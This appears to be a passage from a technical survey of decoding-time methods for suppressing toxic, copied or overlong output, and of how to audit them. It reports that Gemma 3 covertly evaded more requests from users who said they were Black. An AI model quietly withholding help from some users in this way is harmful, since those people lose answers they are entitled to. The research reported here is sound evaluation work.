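The word filter, a hard method, and the vocabulary shift, a soft one, both give each word a fixed treatment, and they performed almost equally well. PPLM scored far better, partly because of how Gehman and colleagues sampled. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2, so they drew only 10 continuations per opening instead of 25, which gave PPLM fewer chances to produce a toxic one. With 10 independent draws, GPT-2's figure for toxic openings would have been between 57% and 88%. PPLM's 49% is still an improvement, but perhaps a much smaller one than it appears in the table.

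CALM offers a cleaner test, because its soft and hard versions target the same words at the same moments. Its purpose is to stop reasoning models from overthinking. At the end of each reasoning step, the program asks the model for a trial answer on the side. Once four trial answers in a row agree, it starts to suppress "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which often introduce another round of doubt. The hard version blocks them, while the soft version changes their logits by

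b = −10(1 − ρ^c)

where c is the number of times the model has used these words since the answers agreed, and ρ is a constant just below 1. With ρ = 0.98, the penalty is zero at first, 1.8 after ten uses and 6.4 after fifty.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on DeepSeek's reasoning models, using four sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. The table gives averages over all five sets.

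| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, hard | Tokens saved, soft | Tokens saved, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 64.6% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 21.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 70.6% | 72.8% | 72.1% | 14.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-32B | 73.2% | 72.9% | 73.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| Llama-8B | 50.0% | 49.9% | 50.2% | 18.4% | 21.1% |

The hard mask saved more tokens than the soft penalty on every model, as expected, because the soft penalty starts at zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that which version is more accurate depends on the model, but the two never differ in accuracy by more than 0.8 points, which may be chance. When they varied ρ on Qwen-7B, accuracy was 61.9% at 0.95, 67.1% at 0.98 and 63.8% at 0.99, changes too erratic to be an effect of the penalty's size.

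The choice of words to mask made a bigger difference. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen-7B scored 92.3% with the three words masked and used 2,843 tokens on average, compared with 3,847 when nothing was masked. When Liu and colleagues also masked "So", "But", "Therefore", "However" and "Maybe", accuracy fell to 90.1% and the average answer grew to 3,316 tokens. Masking only "Therefore" made answers longer than masking nothing. A model can do without "Wait" once it has settled on an answer, but it apparently has trouble finishing an argument without "Therefore".

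This also explains why CALM's mask did so little damage, while Kamijo and colleagues' blocking of preferred words ruined many answers. CALM blocks only three dispensable words, and only after the answer has stabilised. It also measures the token count, which it is meant to reduce, so the results would have shown if the model had expressed the same doubt in other words.

### Filtering by the chance of a safe ending

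Value-filtered decoding, the method that Einbinder and colleagues propose, replaces the word list with a value function:

V(x, y) = P(the finished response is safe | prompt x, text so far y)

This is the probability that the response will end up safe if the model continues on its own. The method sets a threshold c, removes every next token that would bring V below c, and renormalises the rest:

Q(v) = P(v) / Z if V(v) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

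Here V(v) is the value after adding token v, and Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. The usual alternative, exponential reweighting with V as the score, multiplies each P(v) by e^(λV(v)).

Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, if every token the model may choose must have a value of at least c. Dymetman proves that exponential reweighting is the smallest change if only the average value has to reach a given level. The six-token example shows the difference using invented values and a threshold of 0.5, with the constant λ set to 3.87 so that reweighting gives the same average value as the filter.

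| Next token | Value | Model alone | Filtered | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 |
| moron | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.03 |
| fool | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| person | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| friend | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| colleague | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

Both methods raise the chance of a safe response from 26% to 76%. Reweighting does this with a divergence of 0.89 nats, and filtering with 1.20 nats. But reweighting leaves a 12% chance of an insult and changes the balance among the acceptable words, reversing the model's preference for "person" over "friend".

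Reweighting also changes the odds when all the candidates are rated safe. If every candidate has a value between 0.90 and 0.99, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 changes nothing, but reweighting with the same λ still raises the odds of the safest word against the least safe one by about 40%. In theory, a developer could avoid this by recalculating λ at every step, since it would be zero wherever the average value is already high enough. The methods that Einbinder and colleagues tested use simpler rules with fixed settings.

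### A limit on unnecessary interventions

The threshold also limits how often the filter changes a response that would have been safe anyway. If the model alone answers a prompt safely with probability p, then

P(V ever falls below c | the response is safe) ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

The proof follows one ratio through the response, namely how probable the text so far is among unsafe responses divided by how probable it is among safe ones:

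S = (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p)

S starts at 1, because V equals p before the model has written anything. Among safe responses, the expected next value of S is always its current value. S is also never negative, so by Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches a level a in a safe response is at most 1/a. V falls below c exactly when S rises above (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), and substituting that level for a gives the bound.

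The same formula holds on average over all prompts, with p as the overall share of safe responses. When p is 86%, as is typical in these experiments, a threshold of 0.2 would change at most 4% of safe responses, 0.5 at most 16%, and 0.8 at most 65%. If only half of the responses are safe, the bound for a threshold of 0.5 rises to 100% and is uninformative.

All of this assumes that the program has the exact value of V. In practice, Einbinder and colleagues estimate V with a small neural network that takes the model's activations as input, so they choose the threshold from data instead. They record the lowest estimated value in each of a set of safe responses, then set the threshold as high as they can while keeping the share of these minimums below it just under a target, α. With 860 safe responses and a target of 5%, at most 42 minimums may lie below the threshold.

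This guarantee holds however poor the estimates are, because poor estimates lower the threshold. But it requires the prompts in use to resemble those in the collection, and people trying to get around the filter will send different ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover how much harm the filter catches.

### What happens when no token passes

To apply the filter, the program draws one token from the model and keeps it if its estimated value is high enough. Otherwise it draws 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none does, it takes the one with the highest estimate.

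With exact values, a permitted token would always exist after the first step. The current value is the average of the possible next values, so at least one next token must be at least as good as the current text. With estimates and a limited number of draws, the program may still find no permitted token. The fallback rate was below 10% at most settings, but about 70% at the strictest target on HH-RLHF, a set of prompts that includes many requests for harmful help. The method is a hard block only in theory, and a developer who needs a guarantee has to replace the fallback with a refusal.

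### When errors in the estimates matter

A threshold ignores small errors unless they push a token across the line, while reweighting passes every error on to the probabilities. Einbinder and colleagues calculate the worst case for each, using total variation distance, which is the share of probability that ends up on different tokens. If no estimate is off by more than η, the distance for reweighting is at most

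tanh(λη/2)

The filter's worst case depends on how much probability lies within η of the threshold, and is zero if none does.

In the six-token example, an error of up to 0.05 in each value can't change which tokens the filter blocks, but it can move up to 10% of the probability under reweighting. If errors can reach 0.15, the filter can block "person" by mistake, because an underestimate can drop its value from 0.60 to below 0.50. "Person" holds half the probability the filter permits, so blocking it moves 50% of the probability, compared with at most 28% under reweighting.

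Einbinder and colleagues also simulated a vocabulary of 50 tokens with errors designed to do as much harm as possible. The errors moved each value towards the threshold, and past it if it was close. When most tokens were near the threshold and the error was 0.10, 86% of the filter's choices had true values below the threshold, but the average value of its choices was still 0.04 higher than under reweighting. With fewer tokens near the threshold, the filter's average was 0.11 to 0.24 higher than under reweighting.

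Part of filtering's lead comes from the simulation's requirements rather than from robustness. Every token had to reach the threshold under filtering, but only the average had to reach it under reweighting. Filtering was therefore the stricter rule and would have led even without any errors.

### Tests against three soft methods

Einbinder and colleagues compared their filter with three methods that use the same estimates:

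- Controlled Decoding draws 40 candidates at each step, reweights them by e^(λV) and picks one.
- CARDS aims for a similar distribution by accepting or rejecting candidates at random. A candidate above a moving threshold always passes, and one that falls 0.1 short passes 37% of the time.
- ARGS adds a multiple of V to each candidate's probability and always takes the highest total.

They used three open models of modest size and three sets of prompts, and varied the strength of each method. At a given level of safety, the filter's responses stayed closest in meaning to what the model would have written alone. Its advantage came almost entirely from responses that were already safe, which the other methods made less safe and less helpful. On unsafe responses, all four methods did about equally well. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the three prompt sets, the filter balanced safety and helpfulness no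 better than the other methods.

The table shows how the target rate α changed the filter's results on HH-RLHF. The model alone was harmless 84% of the time.

| Target α | Harmless | Judged helpful | Responses left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 50% | 83% | 69 |
| 25% | 90% | 48% | 64% | 65 |
| 45% | 94% | 45% | 44% | 62 |
| 65% | 96% | 43% | 31% | 57 |
| 85% | 96% | 42% | 13% | 45 |

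At the 5% setting, the filter changed 17% of all responses but only about 5% of the safe ones, so most of the responses it changed must have been harmful. Yet the share of harmless responses didn't rise, so the filter evidently replaced many harmful responses with other harmful ones. At the 45% setting, it improved safety by about ten points, but by the same reasoning, roughly two-thirds of the responses it changed would have been safe without it.

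The soft methods changed every response, but that figure overstates how much they interfere. Two random samples from the same model also differ, and Controlled Decoding draws tokens in a different way, so it would probably produce new text even at a strength of zero. The filter keeps what the model draws unless the draw fails the filter's check.

The safety scores depend heavily on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which labelled the responses used to train the network that estimates V and also judged the results. If it mislabels some kind of harmful text as safe, the filter will let that text through and the test will count it as safe. Einbinder and colleagues agreed with its labels in 256 of 280 cases, or 91%, after adjusting its instructions to better match human judgement. The 9% error rate is about as large as the improvement at α = 45%. The comparison between methods is more trustworthy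 than the absolute scores, because all four methods use the same estimates and the same judge.

The judge also had to count complying with a harmful request as helpful and refusing one as unhelpful, so some of the fall from 50% to 42% is what a developer would want.

### Adding noise to the estimates

Einbinder and colleagues tested robustness on real text by adding random noise to the estimated values at every step. The noise levels are multiples of the normal variation in the estimates over a response. The table gives the share of harmless responses.

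| Prompts and method | No noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, filter | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Controlled Decoding | 90.5% | 91.5% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, filter | 93.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Controlled Decoding | 79.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails, filter | 92.5% | 90.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 89.5% |
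| BeaverTails, Controlled Decoding | 88.5% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 90.0% | 87.0% |

The filter was ahead in 14 of 15 comparisons, and Einbinder and colleagues take this as support for their theory. But it was also ahead without noise, and noise did not hurt it any less. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter lost 6 points between no noise and the highest noise level, while Controlled Decoding lost none. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

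The weak setting used for Controlled Decoding explains much of this. Einbinder and colleagues set λ to 0.2 so that both methods would aim for a similar threshold. At that strength, the odds of picking a token that is certain to end safely over one that is certain to end badly rise by only 22%. Reweighting this weak has little effect on safety, and noise in the estimates barely changes its results. A test at λ = 10, the strongest setting in the main experiment, would have been a better check of the claim that reweighting amplifies errors.

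### Mixing in a safer model to prevent copying

Anchored Decoding estimates the risk in another way, by comparing two models. He and colleagues pair a powerful "risky" model, which may have memorised copyrighted books, with a small "safe" one trained only on openly licensed text. At each step, they look for the distribution closest to the risky model's that stays within a KL budget of the safe model's. The answer is a weighted geometric mean:

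Q ∝ P_safe^w × P_risky^(1−w)

The program finds the smallest weight w that stays within the budget. Where the models already agree, w is zero and the text comes from the risky model alone.

Suppose the next word of a famous novel has a probability of 0.98 in the risky model and 0.01 in the safe one. With a budget of 0.5 nats, the mixture gives it a probability of 0.22. The model could still produce that one word, but copying a passage requires many such words, and the chance of producing ten in a row is less than one in a million.

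Unused budget carries over to later steps, so the model can use more where it needs a rare name or fact. The method deducts from the starting budget when the prompt itself looks memorised, because copying tends to begin early in a response. Together, the budgets limit how far the whole response can move from the safe model on average.

He and colleagues measured copying by giving the models passages from 16 copyrighted novels and combining six measures of overlap between the output and the real continuation. They then tested which methods could close at least 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one, and how good the text still was. The table shows the best results for Llama 3.1 70B paired with TinyComma, a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that a web search supported, and fluency is scored from 1 to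 5.

| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.2 |
| RCAD | 0.37 | 3.4 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.8 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.0 |

MemFree, the hard block on exact runs of tokens, reached the 75% mark only with this pair. It missed the mark with five others, although He and colleagues tried blocking runs as short as three tokens. RCAD penalises words that become more likely when the model sees the protected passage. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words from the small model. CP-Fuse balances two models, but its designers assumed that both would be equally capable and would have memorised different books, so this test put it at a disadvantage.

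Anchored Decoding and MemFree also differ in what they look for, so Anchored Decoding's better results don't prove that soft methods are better. A variant of Anchored Decoding gives a fairer comparison. It keeps the same budget and debt, but instead of mixing the two models, it uses the risky model when that fits the budget and the safe model otherwise. This hard switch balanced copying and quality less well than mixing did. In the example above, it would lower the word's probability to 0.01, and it would do the same to a harmless fact that only the larger model knows.

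Mixing also adds little time when the safe model is small. Anchored Decoding took 1.1 times as long as the risky model alone, and RCAD took twice as long. MemFree caused no measurable slowdown.

### Hard and soft rules for robots

Some robots choose movements much as a language model chooses words, by scoring a fixed set of actions and picking one at each step. SafeDec applies safety rules to such robots, such as never entering a marked area. It uses a simple model of the robot's motion to predict where each action would lead. The hard version blocks any action whose predicted position breaks a rule.

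The soft version uses a robustness score r, which is positive when the robot obeys the rule with room to spare and negative when it breaks it. It adds a bonus to every logit:

z′ = z + β·exp(αr)

The constants α and β set the strength. Kapoor and colleagues expect the hard version to interfere more with the robot's task. They also point out that the motion model can be wrong. If it wrongly predicts a collision, a mask blocks a safe action, while the soft version still lets the robot choose it. However, the soft version may sometimes let the robot pick an action that does break the rule. Kapoor and colleagues tested both versions on three existing navigation systems.

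As a side effect, the formula can push a robot to keep far away from a hazard even when a closer path is safe, much as exponential reweighting favours "friend" over "person". With α = β = 1, actions with scores of −1, 1 and 2 get bonuses of 0.4, 2.7 and 7.4. The action scoring 1, which just satisfies the rule, gains a factor of about 10 in odds over the one scoring −1, which breaks it. The action scoring 2, which leaves more room, gains a factor of about 107 over the one scoring 1.

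Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) point out in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* that SafeDec looks only one step ahead. That is enough for a rule such as "always avoid this area", but not for "reach a charger within 60 steps", because no single move breaks the second rule until it is too late to reach the charger. The same problem arises when a language model starts a sentence that nearly always ends in an insult.

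For each action, their program checks whether a second controller, built only to satisfy the rule, could still satisfy it afterwards. It scores yes as 1 and no as 0, then makes the smallest change to the robot's probabilities that keeps the average score at least δ. They set δ to 1, which removes every action that fails the check. At δ = 0.95, the same calculation would give a soft penalty just large enough to lower the total probability of failing actions to 5%. Hard and soft methods can thus be two settings of the same calculation, and the developer chooses between them by deciding how much failure to accept.

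### Why the results conflict

Removing tokens with a value filter did better than scaling them down in Einbinder and colleagues' tests, but a hard switch between models did worse than mixing them in He and colleagues' tests. The value filter removes only the tokens that fail and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, whereas the switch discards everything the stronger model contributed at that step, including its factual knowledge.

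Differences in how strongly the methods were applied explain other results. CALM's penalty saved fewer tokens than its mask because the penalty starts at zero, and Controlled Decoding looked weak in the noise test partly because its setting was weak. Jon and colleagues judged a penalty and a filter similar when the two let through about as many forbidden words. Testing a single setting of each method gives little evidence about which is better. The main experiment by Einbinder and colleagues and the one by He and colleagues are more informative because both compare ranges of settings.

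How well a soft method works also depends on how many tokens the harmful text takes. A soft method that leaves each word of a memorised passage a 22% chance can still prevent copying, because the model would have to choose the memorised word many times in a row. A slur takes only a word or two, so if a soft method leaves it a 22% chance at one point in a response, more than one response in five will contain it.

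## Testing whether suppression worked

Published results come from other people's models and prompts, so a developer has to test a method on the system they plan to release. The test compares the model with and without suppression on several measures, because a method can score well on one and fail on another.

| Measurement | Failure it catches | What the failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Count forbidden strings in finished responses | A gap in the list or the software | A listed word appears with a capital or after a quotation mark |
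| Have people or a separate judge model rate the meaning | Harm that returns in other words | No forbidden strings, but an unchanged harm rating |
| Measure quality on ordinary tasks | Damage to the model | Few harmful responses, but wrong answers, loops or needless refusals |
| Count changes to responses that were already safe | Unnecessary interventions | Good average quality, but altered titles, names and quotations |
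| Sample each prompt many times | Rare failures | One clean response per prompt, then an insult on the 300th try |

The string search should ignore capitals and reduce words to their dictionary form, because exact matching missed a quarter of the forbidden words in Jon and colleagues' translations. Raters should not know which version of the model wrote a response. If the developer wants to hide a particular idea, raters can try to guess it from the responses, as in Candussio and colleagues' game of Taboo.

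To check quality, the developer should count how many of the product's real tasks the model still solves, as Kamijo and colleagues did. The developer should also include harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as those in the public set XSTest. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?" The safety classifier it introduces wrongly flagged 4% of such prompts.

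Changes to safe responses are harder to count, because two random samples can differ even without suppression. One solution is to add a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and pick the token with the highest total, which samples tokens with exactly their softmax probabilities. If the runs with and without suppression use the same random numbers and no top-k or top-p filter, a block or penalty changes the chosen token only where the model would otherwise have picked a listed one. Responses that never reach such a point stay identical.

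### An audit of 1,000 responses

Suppose a developer blocks a list of 40 insults. They test the model with and without the block on 1,000 different prompts, many of them provocative, and a judge model marks each response as insulting or not. They then repeat the test with a value filter and with a strong steering vector. The numbers are invented.

| Measurement | No suppression | Word block | Value filter | Strong steering |
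|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a listed insult | 180 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Responses rated insulting | 240 | 205 | 60 | 25 |
| Safe responses changed, of 760 | – | 30 | 91 | 760 |
| Ordinary tasks solved, of 500 | 410 | 409 | 401 | 290 |

The word block reduced the number of insulting responses by only 15%, from 240 to 205. Without the block, 180 responses contained a listed word, and 150 of those were insulting. With the block, 115 of the 150 were still insulting because the model used a synonym or paraphrase. Another 90 insulting responses never used a listed word, so the block did not affect them. A string count alone would miss both groups and make the block look perfect. The block also changed 30 harmless responses, which the developer should read to see whether it spoiled a book title or a quotation.

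The steering vector left the fewest insults, but with it the model fails almost half of its ordinary tasks. The value filter is the best of the three. It removed three-quarters of the insulting responses and changed 12% of the safe ones, and the developer can limit that share in advance with Einbinder and colleagues' threshold. The loss of 9 tasks in 500 could be chance, so it would be worth testing the filter on a larger set. The developer could also add the word block to the filter to catch the 12 responses that still contain a listed insult.

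### Scoring effect, knowledge and speed together

Wei, Shi and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, CoTaEval, in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024). In one test they trained Llama 2 7B on news articles until it could reproduce them, then tried several ways to stop the copying. They compared the output with the originals using eight measures, from exact matches to similarity of meaning. They also asked the model about facts in the protected articles, since copyright doesn't cover facts.

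The win rate in the table is the chance that a method beats another randomly chosen method at avoiding similarity. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench scores conversational answers out of 10.

| Method | Win rate | Facts from the articles | MMLU | MT-Bench | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| Written instruction | 54.1% | 33.4 | 34.0 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
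| MemFree (hard block) | 24.8% | 36.2 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| RCAD (soft penalty) | 41.7% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning, preference optimisation | 66.2% | 28.3 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning, gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 | 1.00 |

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget something. Both versions of unlearning prevented similar text best, but they also made the model forget many of the facts. With preference optimisation, the MMLU score barely fell while the conversation score halved, so a developer who ran only MMLU would have missed the damage.

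A quality test has to include prompts that trigger the suppression method. RCAD intervenes only when it finds a protected article close to the prompt. Most of the test questions did not trigger it, so its only apparent drawback was slower generation. When Wei and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which RCAD always found the right article, the facts score fell from 40.5 to 5.7.

The ranking also depends on the model. In a second test, the researchers put the protected news article in the prompt instead of training the model on it. The instruction had a higher win rate than MemFree on the 7B model (59.1% to 45.7%) but a lower one on the 70B model (28.4% to 62.8%). Also, win rates only rank methods against each other, so they don't show how much copying remains.

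### What a clean result proves

Suppose the developer improves the filter, repeats the audit and finds no insulting responses in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of 1,000 responses finds no insults, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A service that writes a million similar responses a day could still produce 3,000 insults daily. One failure in the test raises the limit to 0.47%, and five raise it to 1.05%. The developer needs about 30,000 responses without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence.

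Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the chance of a harmful response to one prompt with the same exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval. They split the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, which raises the upper limit for 1,000 clean responses from 0.3% to 0.37%.

The calculation assumes that responses are independent. If the developer samples ten responses to each of 100 prompts, and the ten always pass or fail together, the test provides only 100 independent results and the limit is 3%. The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. The limit applies only to the prompts and settings tested. In Nazeri and colleagues' example, a model gave no harmful responses to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0.

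### Sampling each prompt many times

Most safety tests take one response per prompt, often with greedy decoding. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 responses to each request.

| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% of requests | 74.0% |
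| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The requests did not use jailbreaks. Llama and Phi-4 look almost equally safe when each model answers a request once, but over repeated attempts Llama gave a harmful answer to nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4.

These percentages are probably too high, because a judge's mistakes also add up. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 10,000 safe responses. Angell and colleagues used the StrongREJECT judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used it to select responses, mostly to jailbreaks, for human review, and people rated many of them harmless. Developers who sample this heavily should have someone read the flagged responses and report the estimated probability of a harmful response for each prompt, as well as whether one ever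 occurred.

Sampling thousands of responses to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They steer the model's activations towards harmful answers, sample k responses from the steered model, and correct for the steering:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) Σ h(x)·P(x)/Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, P is the probability of x under the model being tested, and Q is its probability under the steered model. A harmful response with a probability of 0.0001 under P and 0.02 under Q counts as 0.005 of a failure. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. To test a penalty or mask this way, the developer must calculate P with the suppression switched on.

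Nazeri and colleagues also use steering to search for harmful responses, but they add up the probabilities those responses had without steering. If a search finds three different insulting responses with probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0002 and 0.0001, the chance of an insult is at least 0.0007, provided the judge is right about all three. The search can prove that a suppression method fails, but not that it works, because it may miss harmful responses.

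### Toxicity scores and human readers

Much of the early research on suppression relied on Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Gehman and colleagues labeled 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, and their labels matched the classifier's on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 texts.

Automatic toxicity scores become less reliable as suppression improves. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) combined several methods, including filtering the training data and choosing the least toxic of several outputs. The share of toxic openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 87% to 8%. Human raters also found less toxicity, but after the strongest suppression they judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. In one filtered model's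 output, 30% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

As suppression makes harmful responses rarer, a larger share of a classifier's flags are false. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of safe ones. If 240 of 1,000 responses are harmful, it flags 216 of them and 38 safe ones, so 85% of its flags are correct. If suppression reduces the harmful responses to 20 of 1,000, it flags 18 of them and 49 safe ones, so only 27% of its flags are correct. A developer who kept strengthening the method to remove the remaining flags would mostly be removing harmless text.

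*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, a classifier that closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored Gehman and colleagues' prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The classifier also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would have missed a slur later in a story. Researchers used it both to label the training data for DExperts and to evaluate the results.

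The older toxicity percentages are therefore hard to reproduce or compare across papers, though comparisons within one paper are more reliable. For new tests, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or a fixed version of an open classifier.

### Dialects and mentions of identity

False alarms affect some people's language more than others'. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods on GPT-2. PPLM raised perplexity on harmless tweets by a factor of 2.1 for those in white-aligned English and 4.3 for those that mentioned minority identities. With GeDi, which adjusts the model's probabilities using a second, smaller model, perplexity on African American English went from about three times that on white-aligned English without the method to almost 400 times at its strongest setting.

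Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators often mislabeled African American English as toxic, and many toxic comments mention minorities in order to attack them. The methods therefore learned to avoid the dialect and words for minority groups along with the abuse.

This kind of bias can also have little effect on perplexity. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a fraction ε of outputs, the average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on a text of n tokens rises by at most −ln(ε)/n. If a filter makes every text about actresses 100 times rarer, the loss on a 100-token text rises by 4.6/100, or 0.046 nats per token, and perplexity rises by only 5%. Developers should therefore also count how often the model writes about each group.

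Newer work finds a related but less simple pattern in current kinds of models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score answers during training and can also serve as judges. On average, they were 4 percentage points less accurate at picking the better answer when a program had translated the texts into African American Language. All 17 gave these translations lower scores than the originals. On pairs written by people, however, only 6 of the 17 gave the mainstream version higher scores, so some of the apparent bias may come from awkward translations.

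*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that Gemma 3 reacted more to a stated identity than to dialect. When users said they were Black, the model evaded 28.6% of their requests without openly refusing, compared with 20.0% for users who said they were white. When users wrote in African American English without stating an identity, it evaded 5.3%. Counting open refusals would have missed nearly all of this evasion, because the whole dataset contained only 38 of them.

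Neither study tested a penalty, a block or a steering vector, so developers can't assume that these methods have become fairer since 2021. They should report every measurement separately for each dialect and group, with enough prompts for each. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts are in one dialect, the true failure rate for that dialect could still be about 6% even if the test finds no failures.

### Judges that share a model with the method

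Einbinder and colleagues used one model both to label their filter's training data and to judge the results, which can hide a lot of harm. Suppose 60 of the 240 insulting responses in the audit are sarcastic, and the model can't recognise sarcasm. A filter that learned the model's labels perfectly would remove the other 180, and the same model would then detect no insults, although the true rate would be 6%. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends using a different judge, or at least different grading rules, for the final results.

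A related model may not be different enough to serve as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how strongly judges favour models trained on text written by the judge or a related model. The average bias was 23.6% when the judge wrote the text, 8.9% when another model in its series did, and 2.8% when a model from a different series did. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose choices resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, found shared errors among 18 models from six families. The more errors a judge shared with a model, the more readily it accepted that model's wrong answers. These experiments mostly concern answer quality and correctness, but shared blind spots about harm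 would have the same effect.

A second judge from another model family is a useful check, but raw agreement can be misleading. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-5.2 and a classifier built on a Mistral model agreed on 98.3% of responses to single requests. Most of those responses were safe, so two judges could agree almost every time by labeling nearly everything safe. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.65. In longer conversations, raw agreement fell to 62.1% and kappa to 0.28. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports a value of 0.23 on a similar statistic for a set of safety judges.

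Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with people. On average, the judges did little better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because another judge had already flagged every response as harmful, so accuracy should be higher on ordinary responses.

People therefore have to check the judge on the suppressed model's own output. *BARC-Bench* (2026) checked GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements of whether AI agents had acted unsafely in 300 attempts at tasks. The judge agreed with the majority of three reviewers 90.0% of the time, and pairs of reviewers agreed with each other 93.3% of the time. But the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts, which may have pushed them towards agreement.

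Developers can use such a check to correct the final count. In the audit, the judge flagged 60 of the value filter's responses. Suppose raters read all 60 and find 42 insulting. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms in this way, but this correction leaves out the insults the judge missed. Suppose the raters also read a random 200 of the 940 unflagged responses and find six insults, or 3%. That suggests the judge missed about 28 insults, which brings the total to about 70. Because the raters found only six, the number missed could be from about 10 to 60. Reading more of the unflagged responses is the best way to narrow that range.
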